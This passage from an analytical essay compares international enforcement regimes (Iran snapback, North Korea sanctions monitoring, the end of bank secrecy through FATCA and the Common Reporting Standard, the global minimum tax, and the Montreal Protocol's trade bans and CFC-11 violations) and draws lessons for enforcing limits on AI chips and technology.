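The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran foresaw that Russia or China might protect Iran if it cheated, so they wrote an unusual procedure, known as snapback, into the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal. If any party to the deal complained that Iran was in significant breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

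The United States tried to use the snapback procedure in August 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which still had that right, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues* reports that Britain and Canada also reimposed sanctions on people linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Russia and China declared the return of the UN sanctions invalid. Snapback had bypassed their vetoes, but it gave other governments no means to make them enforce the sanctions, and China was the main buyer of Iran's oil.

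The sanctions on North Korea met a similar obstacle. Since 2009 a UN panel of experts had investigated breaches of them and regularly published its findings, tracking front companies, thefts by hackers and ships that passed oil to one another at sea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained and the Council's other 13 members voted in favour. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. It closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remain in force because they have no end date and any permanent member can veto their removal.

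In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the work. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including shipments of artillery ammunition. Its second, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024. The team can draw on its members' intelligence, and no veto can close it. But it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China, the two countries best placed to stop North Korea's banned trade, are not members.

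## How tax havens were made to give up bank secrecy

Tax havens, places where foreigners keep money or book profits to escape tax at home, had far more to lose from outside pressure than North Korea did. Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands earned much of their income by managing foreigners' money, and their banks needed access to American markets to do it.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that about 8% of the world's household financial wealth sat in tax havens in the late 2000s. Most of its owners did not declare it. A French bank reports its customers' interest and dividends to the French tax authority, so a French household can hardly hide them. A Swiss bank sent no such report, and a 1934 law made it a crime for a Swiss banker to reveal a client's name. Havens profited from being the exception, because secrecy was worth more to savers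 when their own governments taxed them more thoroughly. Yet by 2018 all the large offshore centres were sending account details to foreign tax authorities every year, and nobody had used force to make them do so.

### The case against UBS

The United States first targeted UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland. UBS had bought the American brokerage Paine Webber in 2000 and agreed to report clients who held American securities to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS managers instead helped American clients move their assets into accounts in the names of sham companies, so that no American owner appeared in the records. Prosecutors alleged that Swiss bankers made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 alone to discuss these accounts, and that UBS staff used encrypted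 laptops to avoid detection.

American investigators learned much of this from Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June 2008. That month a court in Miami allowed the IRS to demand the records of American clients whose names it did not yet know. A grand jury indicted a senior UBS executive in November, and the bank was the obvious next defendant. Its undeclared American business brought in roughly $200 million a year, a small part of its revenue. A criminal charge could have ended its whole American business, and perhaps the bank itself, months after the Swiss state had rescued it in the financial crisis.

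UBS settled U.S. tax charges in February 2009 for $780 million. Crook, in *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges*, notes that $380 million of this was profit from the business and the rest was tax the United States had lost. UBS also gave up the names of some 250 clients. Switzerland's financial regulator ordered it to, because volunteering the names would have broken Swiss law.

That August the Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 more accounts. The two governments kept the selection criteria secret until November, after an IRS amnesty closed, and the U.S. Department of Justice warned that anyone identified this way could not use the amnesty. UBS had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts, so a client who stayed silent faced roughly a one in four chance of exposure. More than 14,700 Americans, with accounts at UBS and elsewhere, came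 forward before the amnesty ended.

Some clients had already moved to other Swiss banks. Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, accepted such clients and seems to have thought it was safe because it had no branches abroad. But it needed an account with a bank in the United States to handle dollars. In 2012 American prosecutors charged Wegelin and seized about $16 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $2.6 billion.

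Prosecuting every bank in this way would have taken decades, so in August 2013 the United States offered not to prosecute most of the others if they disclosed what they had done and paid a penalty. The penalty was 20% of the undeclared American money a bank had held in August 2008, 30% for accounts opened between then and the end of February 2009, and 50% for accounts opened later. Banks that had taken on clients fleeing UBS therefore paid the highest rate. Banks also had to report where departing clients had sent their money, which gave investigators leads in other havens. Eighty banks had signed agreements by January 2016, and together they paid more than $1.3 billion.

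### Treaties signed under threat

While American prosecutors dealt with banks, the G20 group of large economies put pressure on governments through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that writes international tax rules. In April 2009 the OECD named 42 havens that fell short of its standard, which they could meet by signing at least 12 treaties to exchange tax information. The G20 announced that the era of bank secrecy was over and threatened economic sanctions on any haven that refused. Within five days every haven had promised to sign, and by the end of the year they had concluded more than 300 treaties.

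The treaties required little of the havens. A government could request information only about a named taxpayer, and only with a well-documented suspicion, which is hard to form without knowing that an account exists. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 such requests under more than 80 tax treaties. Havens also signed almost a third of their 2009 treaties with one another, which helped them reach the 12 they needed without exposing many real clients.

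Johannesen and Zucman studied how depositors responded, using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. The data covered the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, quarterly from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that had not. A treaty cut the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of these deposits belonged to companies that were not evading tax, so if evaders held half of the total, their deposits fell by about 22%.

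Little of the money returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion, and each extra treaty a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. A wealth manager for one of the richest people in France was recorded suggesting that $160 million move from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

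The figures cover bank deposits but not shares or bonds, and about a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to entities in other havens, which hid the real owners. Even so, the movement of deposits between havens is hard to explain except as a response to the treaties. It also showed a flaw in signing treaties one at a time, because each haven that signs raises the benefit of defying (*B* in the inequality) for those that haven't. For example, if ten havens each hold 10 units of hidden money, and nine sign and lose a fifth of theirs to the tenth, the tenth's holdings rise from 10 to 28. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement covering all havens at once would work better.

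### How the American reporting law works

By then Congress had passed a law that reached banks almost everywhere. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of March 2010 works as follows:

1. A foreign bank registers with the IRS and receives an identification number.
2. It searches its accounts for signs of an American owner, such as an American birthplace, address or telephone number.
3. Every year it reports the names, balances and income of its American clients.
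4. Before paying interest, dividends or certain other American income to a foreign bank, the payer checks whether the bank is on the IRS's list. If it is not, and no exemption applies, the payer deducts 30% and sends the money to the IRS.
5. A payer that should have deducted the money and did not is liable for it.

A bank that holds $2 billion of American securities for itself and its customers, paying 4% a year, brings in $80 million a year. If the bank refuses to register, it and its customers lose 30% of that income, or $24 million a year. Customers with nothing to hide will move to a bank that has registered. Profits of, say, $3 million from secret American accounts cannot make up for these losses.

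The penalty was also unusually certain. The payers made the deductions and risked their own money if they did not, so no official had to decide, case by case, whether punishing a Swiss or Singaporean bank was worth a diplomatic quarrel. A bank that openly refused was almost certain to be punished (*d* was close to 1), while a bank that complied escaped the deduction (so *c* was close to zero). A bank that registered and then concealed clients was harder to catch, but it risked the treatment UBS had received.

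Many banks could not comply on their own because secrecy or privacy laws at home forbade them to send clients' details abroad. They faced a US tax if they refused and prosecution at home if they complied, so they pressed their governments to resolve the conflict. The United States offered those governments two types of agreement. Under the more common type, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under the other, which Switzerland chose, the government permits its banks to report to the IRS directly. More than 100 jurisdictions reached agreements, and the first data arrived in 2015.

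The cost fell mostly on people and firms outside the United States. Banks had to pay for the searches and reports, and some closed the accounts of Americans living abroad because keeping them open was no longer worth the trouble. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in 2022 that the IRS had spent about $574 million on the system and had done little enforcement with the information it received.

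### From an American law to a common standard

FATCA made it much easier for other governments to ask for the same thing. Banks had already built systems to find foreign clients, and havens had already changed their laws for the United States, so the havens could no longer argue that automatic reporting was impossible. Those in the European Union (EU) were also bound by a 2011 directive, which required any member that gave a non-member wider tax cooperation to offer it to any other member that asked. Luxembourg, which had resisted automatic reporting for years, announced in April 2013 that it would accept it.

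The G20 endorsed automatic exchange as a global standard that September, and in 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard. It requires banks, insurers and asset managers to identify account owners who are resident in other countries, including many who own accounts through private companies, and to report balances, interest, dividends and the proceeds of sales to their local tax authority. That authority then sends the information to the owner's country of residence once a year, without waiting for a request. A few countries began in 2017, and Switzerland and most others followed in 2018.

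The standard has no equivalent of the 30% deduction. Governments that joined relied instead on peer reviews, the general threat of blacklisting, and the fact that the other havens were joining too. A haven that gives up secrecy loses fewer clients if its rivals do the same, because the clients have fewer places to go. Joining together therefore removed much of the incentive to hold out that the 2009 treaties had created.

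### How the blacklists work

The OECD's 2009 list emptied within days because governments only had to make promises to leave it. The EU began its own list in December 2017, with 17 jurisdictions. Officials assess countries outside the EU on whether they exchange tax information, whether their tax regimes attract profits without real activity, and whether they follow agreed rules against corporate tax avoidance. A government that falls short can promise reforms by a deadline and go on a second, milder list. If it makes no promise or misses the deadline, it goes on the blacklist, which finance ministers normally revise twice a year. Member states then apply at least one tax penalty to dealings with that jurisdiction, such as a special withholding tax or a ban on companies deducting payments they make there.

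The threat of being put on the EU's list works better on governments that have something to lose. Many changed their laws to stay off it, but American Samoa has been listed since the beginning and Panama since 2020. The EU does not assess its own members, several of which help companies to avoid tax. In October 2025, three of the 11 jurisdictions on the list were US territories. The United States itself has never been listed, although the criteria include joining the Common Reporting Standard, which it has not done.

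The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments set up in 1989, deals with money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its members assess one another's laws and enforcement. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a "grey list". Listing carries no formal penalty, but banks treat transactions with these countries as riskier, ask more questions and sometimes withdraw. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average, though listed countries may have other problems that deter investors.

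The task force tells its members to take countermeasures in the worst cases. In 2025 its blacklist consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. All three were already under heavy sanctions, so another warning to banks could have little effect on them.

### How far evasion fell

The best evidence on automatic exchange comes from Denmark, whose tax authority gave researchers every report it received from foreign banks, about 650,000 a year. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched these reports to the income, wealth and international bank transfers of the whole Danish population. To measure how much money people moved back to Denmark, they compared how transfers from people's own foreign accounts and payments from other people changed after governments announced automatic exchange. They also audited a random sample of taxpayers whose declared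 income did not match the banks' reports.

The estimates are firmest for wealth that people held in their own names. Without the exchange, Danes would have had about 30 billion kroner of such wealth hidden abroad in 2019. They had moved 44% of this back to Denmark and had begun to declare another 20%. The tax authority could see a further 12% but had to audit the owners before it could collect, and the remaining 24% was still out of reach. The wealth people had brought home or declared, together with what audits had already corrected, closed 67% of the gap.

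The total amount of hidden wealth is less certain than the changes in behaviour, but an estimate from separate data gave a similar figure. Boas and colleagues think the result should roughly hold for other countries with well-funded tax authorities, and cite later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements. Developing countries may gain less because they have less capacity to process the reports, according to the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*.

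Detection was good but far from complete. In 2019 more than 20,000 Danes sent money to or from the same foreign account of their own in two successive years, so each had an account that a bank should have reported. The tax authority could match only 48% of them to a report, partly because it could identify the taxpayer in only 68% of all reports. After allowing for that, Boas and colleagues estimated that about 30% of these people, who held 17% of the group's foreign wealth, went unreported. Danish officials cannot audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's government collects none of the tax that better reporting would bring in.

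Global estimates are rougher but point the same way. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. Before 2013, households kept wealth equal to about a tenth of world income in havens and declared little of it. They still keep about as much there, but the report's central estimate is that only around a quarter of it escapes tax.

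Studies of the reports themselves suggest more caution. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues) uses aggregate data from 26 countries and estimates that the standard covered between 38% and 93% of offshore financial wealth in the countries with the most detailed data. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello) estimates that havens report about 40% less wealth than they actually hold. Before the standard took effect, some owners bought real estate, which it did not cover. Others hid behind layers of companies, or controlled the lightly regulated investment firm that was supposed to report on them.

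### The country that did not join

The United States receives data under FATCA but has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under its agreements it sends back some information, mainly about interest and dividends. It does not generally send account balances or look through a company to find its foreign owner. A Brazilian who holds American investments through an American company can therefore stay hidden more easily than an American with an account in Switzerland.

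Other governments have complained about this for years, but they have no penalty comparable to the American one. A European tax on payments to American banks would be legally possible, but it would hurt European companies that depend on those banks, and the United States could respond with a tax of its own. The United States loosened its own disclosure rules in March 2025, when the Treasury dropped a requirement for American companies to tell it who owned them.

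### The minimum tax and the American exemption

A later agreement did include a penalty for states that stayed out. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. They wanted to stop companies from booking their profits in havens and governments from competing for companies by cutting taxes.

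Suppose a company earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Under a 15% minimum, the missing tax is 10, leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings. The haven has the first right to collect it, through a domestic top-up tax. If it declines, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect. If that country has not joined, other members where the group operates can divide the 10 according to the share of the group's staff and property in each. Because of this last rule, the undertaxed profits rule, a state cannot protect its companies by staying out, since other governments will collect the tax instead.

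A haven facing that prospect is better off collecting the tax itself. Bermuda, which had never taxed corporate profits, introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals in 2025, and the Bahamas and Barbados passed top-up taxes. Ireland defended its 12.5% rate until the last days of the 2021 talks. It now expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

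The United States had helped to negotiate the agreement, but Congress never enacted it. Under the undertaxed profits rule, other governments could have taxed American companies on income earned in the United States if tax credits had brought their rate there below 15%. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare retaliation. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise taxes on the American income of people and companies from countries that applied the rule. The increase would have started at five percentage points and grown to as much as 20. The bill was meant to make foreign governments drop the rule, much as FATCA had used a tax on American income to make foreign banks disclose their clients.

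Investors warned that the tax would drive foreign money out of the United States, so carrying out the threat would have hurt the American economy too. The other G7 governments gave way before the tax became law. In late June they agreed to exempt American companies from the parts of the minimum tax that other countries would collect, and Congress removed the retaliatory tax from the bill. The wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the arrangement on 5 January 2026, as Milin and Georges describe in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*.

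For companies with American parents that choose the exemption, the old rules still apply to profits for 2024 and 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

| Part of the minimum tax | Who collects | American groups from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the profit arises | Still pay |
| Income inclusion rule | The country of a parent company | Exempt |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | Exempt |

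American companies therefore still pay Ireland's top-up tax on their Irish profits. If they book profits in a haven that has no such tax, only the United States can now tax those profits further. The US minimum tax on foreign profits lets companies average their taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. Other countries whose tax systems meet the conditions can apply for the same exemption, but in January 2026 only the United States had qualified.

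European institutions disagree about whether the arrangement hurts European companies. The EU's tax commissioner, Hoekstra (2026), told the European Parliament in March that it should create a level playing field and that the Commission would complete its assessment by the time of an OECD review due in 2029. Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee argued in a draft report that European companies were now at a disadvantage. By September the committee had approved a report calling for an estimate of what the exemption costs the 27 members, according to Zazoom Social News' *Il Parlamento Ue* (2026). Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* gives a figure of €14 billion a year, but that is an estimate of all the revenue the EU loses to tax avoidance by American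 multinationals, and much of that loss predates the exemption.

In late 2026, the minimum tax survives, the exemption is in force, and no government has reopened it. The United States has also kept up pressure over a related issue, taxes on the revenue of large digital companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Washington warned the EU in November 2026 against introducing a similar one.

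### What would carry over to a limit on a technology

Pressing companies before governments could also work for limits on a technology. UBS's managers had no national cause to defend and could weigh the profits from one line of business against the loss of the rest. A chip supplier, data-centre operator or insurer with most of its customers in the states that enforce a limit would face a similar choice. Those companies might then lobby their own governments to join in enforcing it, as the banks did. Penalties are also more credible when companies apply them automatically, and are themselves at risk if they don't, than when leaders must approve each one.

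All of this depended on international banks' need for dollars, as did the secondary sanctions on Iran. No other currency is a full substitute. A technology limit would need a comparable chokepoint and would have to cover nearly every possible supplier and host from the start. Otherwise the forbidden activity could move to places the limit doesn't cover, as deposits did after 2009. Restricted chips already reach forbidden buyers through third countries.

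The havens also had little reason to keep resisting. Secrecy brought in fees, but no Swiss government believed the country's survival depended on it, and Swiss banks could go on managing foreigners' money openly. A government that expects a technology to decide its security would have a much stronger reason to defy limits on it. Its country might also be a great power, and in both tax campaigns the great power that objected stayed outside the rules.

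Enforcement can also fail more often against tax evasion and still be useful. Closing two-thirds of a tax gap is a large success, because any recovered revenue helps and officials can still tax a missed account later, with interest. Stopping two-thirds of violators would be close to useless if any one of the rest could cause a catastrophe. If ten states could build a forbidden system and enforcement had an independent 70% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. To bring that down to 10%, enforcement would need about a 99% chance of stopping each state. The campaign against bank secrecy also took ten years from the first court order against UBS to the first Swiss data under the common standard, and a fast-moving technology may not allow that long.

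## Trade bans on outsiders in the ozone treaty

When tax havens signed information treaties one at a time, hidden money moved to the havens that had not signed. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol expected factories to move in the same way if only some countries gave up ozone-destroying chemicals, so they included a penalty for outsiders from the start. Every country has since joined, and the treaty has 198 parties, counting the European Union, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

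The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, did not burn and were barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. But CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. The 1987 treaty required rich countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. Later agreements tightened this to a nearly complete ban, from 1996 for rich countries and from 2010 for developing ones.

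### What Article 4 forbids

The trade rules are in Article 4 of the treaty. The original text, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, worked in steps:

1. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. In practice this ban began in January 1990.
2. From January 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties. A 1990 amendment extended this ban to all members.
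3. Members had three years to list products that contain the chemicals. A year after the list took effect, they had to stop importing those products from non-parties. The list they agreed in 1991 included refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulation panels.
4. Members had five years to decide whether they could also ban or restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

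Members never took the last step, a ban on importing goods from non-parties that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent looks like any other. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that experts judged such a ban impracticable. Import bans on AI services from non-parties could run into the same difficulty if the services gave no sign of how they were made.

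Members also agreed to discourage sales of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for such sales. These rules did not cover equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes, so an outsider could still get help to stop using CFCs.

A country could avoid the trade bans without joining the treaty if it reported its data and a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the limits. A 1992 decision listed by the Ozone Secretariat applied this exemption to Colombia, which had not yet joined. The exemption was an unusually clear form of assurance because it made the penalty depend on a country's compliance rather than its signature.

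Under the amended text published by the Ozone Secretariat, a country that has joined the treaty but not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Members could therefore extend the treaty to more chemicals and still penalize countries that did not accept the new limits.

### Why each new member made it costlier to stay out

Most trade sanctions cost the sender something, but members of the ozone treaty had their own reason to apply the ban. If they cut production while outsiders kept exporting CFCs to them, their factories would lose business and the ozone layer would gain little. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because members wanted to prevent this. He writes that the threat alone changed governments' behavior, so members never had to carry it out.

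He also argues that the ban turned joining into a tipping game, in which a government's best choice depends on how many others have already joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) sets out a general model of such games. In a simplified version, each of 11 identical countries gains 2 from trade with each of the others. Giving up CFCs costs a country 13 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3.

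Without a trade ban, no country gives up CFCs, because doing so would cost it 13 and bring it a benefit of only 3. If all 11 countries gave them up, each would get a benefit of 33 for the same cost.

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, who can then trade only with each other. The table leaves out the benefit from other countries' cuts, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

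| Other countries already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 20 | Stay out |
| 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 | Stay out |
| 7 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 6 | Stay out |
| 8 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 4 | Join |
| 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 | Join |

If *k* other countries have joined, a country does better by joining when 2*k* − 10 is greater than 2(10 − *k*), or when *k* is above 7.5. Once eight countries have joined, the other three want to join too. But the game can also stay at zero members, because a country that joined alone would lose all its trade and also pay for the cuts.

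A treaty can overcome this obstacle by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it. If the threshold in the example is nine, a country loses nothing by ratifying early, and once the treaty takes effect each of the nine has eight partners inside. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, and it reached that threshold in time to take effect in January 1989. Because the threshold counted consumption as well as countries, the founding members had to include the largest markets, whose loss would hurt outsiders most.

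Barrett and Dannenberg also had volunteers play a game of this kind in a laboratory. In some groups, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributing to the common good. These groups tried the link more often but coordinated less reliably. Other groups, where the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, tried it less often but succeeded more often when they did, and ended up better off overall. The model also suggests that if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs, the game is more likely to be one in which staying out is best whatever the others do.

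Wagner (2016) provides evidence that the ozone treaty worked this way. He used the dates on which countries ratified it to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members caused others to join, and that the trade restriction was the reason. His model allows for the possibility that many governments joined at about the same time because membership grew more attractive as CFCs became easier to replace. Individual cases also fit his finding. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 even though it had been expanding its own CFC production. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits to protect its exports.

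### Paying poorer countries to join

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. Both had huge home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so losing trade with members worried them less than it worried South Korea. They also objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, at a time when their own people were beginning to buy refrigerators.

In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

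Payments and trade bans reinforce each other. In the example, if each country that joins receives a payment of 8, only six others must already be members, instead of eight. A payment also gives the recipient something to lose later, because donors can stop paying.

Payments can backfire when they exceed the cost of complying. Barrett describes how a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. He cites an estimate that paying only the cost of destroying the gas would have taken less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

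When Russia, already a member, announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

### How much cheap substitutes explain

Countries might have given up CFCs anyway because replacing them turned out to be cheap, and Barrett accepts much of this explanation. Ozone loss did great harm, substitutes cost little by comparison, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make and sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before the treaty took effect. American officials thought the benefits of cuts were large enough to justify them even if the United States acted alone. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) likewise describes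 the treaty's record as remarkable and highly particular to its circumstances.

Still, substitutes became available partly because governments had promised to close the market for CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that the treaty gave chemical companies certainty. Many early substitutes cost more than CFCs, so a country outside the treaty could have kept using CFCs and sold them to others. The availability of substitutes better explains why the United States and Europe wanted to give up CFCs than why no country kept supplying the remaining demand.

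In the example, a substitute that cuts the cost of giving up CFCs from 13 to 5 makes the tipping point as easy to reach as a payment of 8 does. Countries would switch without any ban if the cost fell below 3, while a ban would fail at a cost of 100 even with ten countries in the treaty. The real cost was probably low enough for the trade ban and the payments to succeed, but not so low that every country would have switched without them.

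In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033, yet by October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had accepted the limits. Substitutes already existed for many uses, and poorer countries could again get money from the fund. But governments could also foresee the ban, so their early acceptance is only weak evidence that it was unnecessary.

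### The illegal production of CFC-11

Some manufacturers went back to CFCs after the global ban. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found the evidence in air samples from remote sites around the world. CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Its concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half, when it should have sped up as old foam leaked less of the gas.

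Two other measurements suggested new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if someone in the north, where most industry is, were releasing more of the gas. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia also began to contain extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013.

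Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the increase. They also considered leakage from old buildings, but the rate would have had to double in 15 years. Factories making other chemicals can produce some CFC-11 by accident, but probably not enough to explain the rise. The most likely source was new, unreported production.

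Hawaii was too far away to show exactly where the CFC-11 came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where pollution arrives in distinct plumes, and weather models to trace each plume's path. Emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year, according to the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that its investigators had already found widespread illegal use in 2018 among Chinese foam makers, for whom CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

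No government threatened China with sanctions, and the trade bans in Article 4 did not apply to China because it was a member of the treaty. Other members asked for information, and the Multilateral Fund, which had paid China to close its CFC plants, reviewed how well China was monitoring the CFC ban. China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and promised stricter enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level.

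Publicity probably helped, but the timing makes it unclear how much. Emissions of related chemicals in eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests illegal production was already declining in 2017, before the first paper came out in May 2018. Researchers had discussed the anomaly at scientific meetings since 2016, so officials may have heard of it early. China's inspectors found far too little illegal production to explain the emissions.

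Quiet pressure had a good chance of working here because the violators were companies trying to save money, and the Chinese government gained little by protecting them. Closing the companies also spared the government embarrassment over a treaty it otherwise supported. The episode is weak evidence of how a government would respond if it had ordered the violation itself.

The first evidence was published more than five years after emissions began to rise, even though CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades. Most of the gas remains in the foam for years, so the illegal producers may have made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, several times what was escaping. The delay did limited damage because ozone loss builds up gradually.

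Scientists never located the source of much of the remaining increase, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station near enough. In 2021, a researcher quoted by the University of Bristol said that members had taken steps to expand the network after the episode. At their meeting in November 2026, members discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries or on further measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, which the treaty now controls, still do not match what countries report, and the members asked their scientists to keep investigating why.

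## Export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them

Advanced AI chips are far harder to make than CFC-11, which Chinese manufacturers could go back to because the chemistry is old and a small factory can manage it. A handful of companies make the best chips, all in the United States or in places that rely on it for protection. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep those chips out of China, which works only while every supplier refuses to sell them there.

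Western governments used the same method against the Soviet bloc. From 1950 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris and kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial technology that its members, eventually 17, would not freely sell to communist countries. No treaty bound them, but any member could veto another's request for an exception, and under a 1951 law the United States could cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet side. Companies still evaded the controls, as when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment in the early 1980s that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, which can block additions to the control lists, and no member can veto another's sales. The United States therefore had to build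 a new coalition to control chips.

### The chip supply chain

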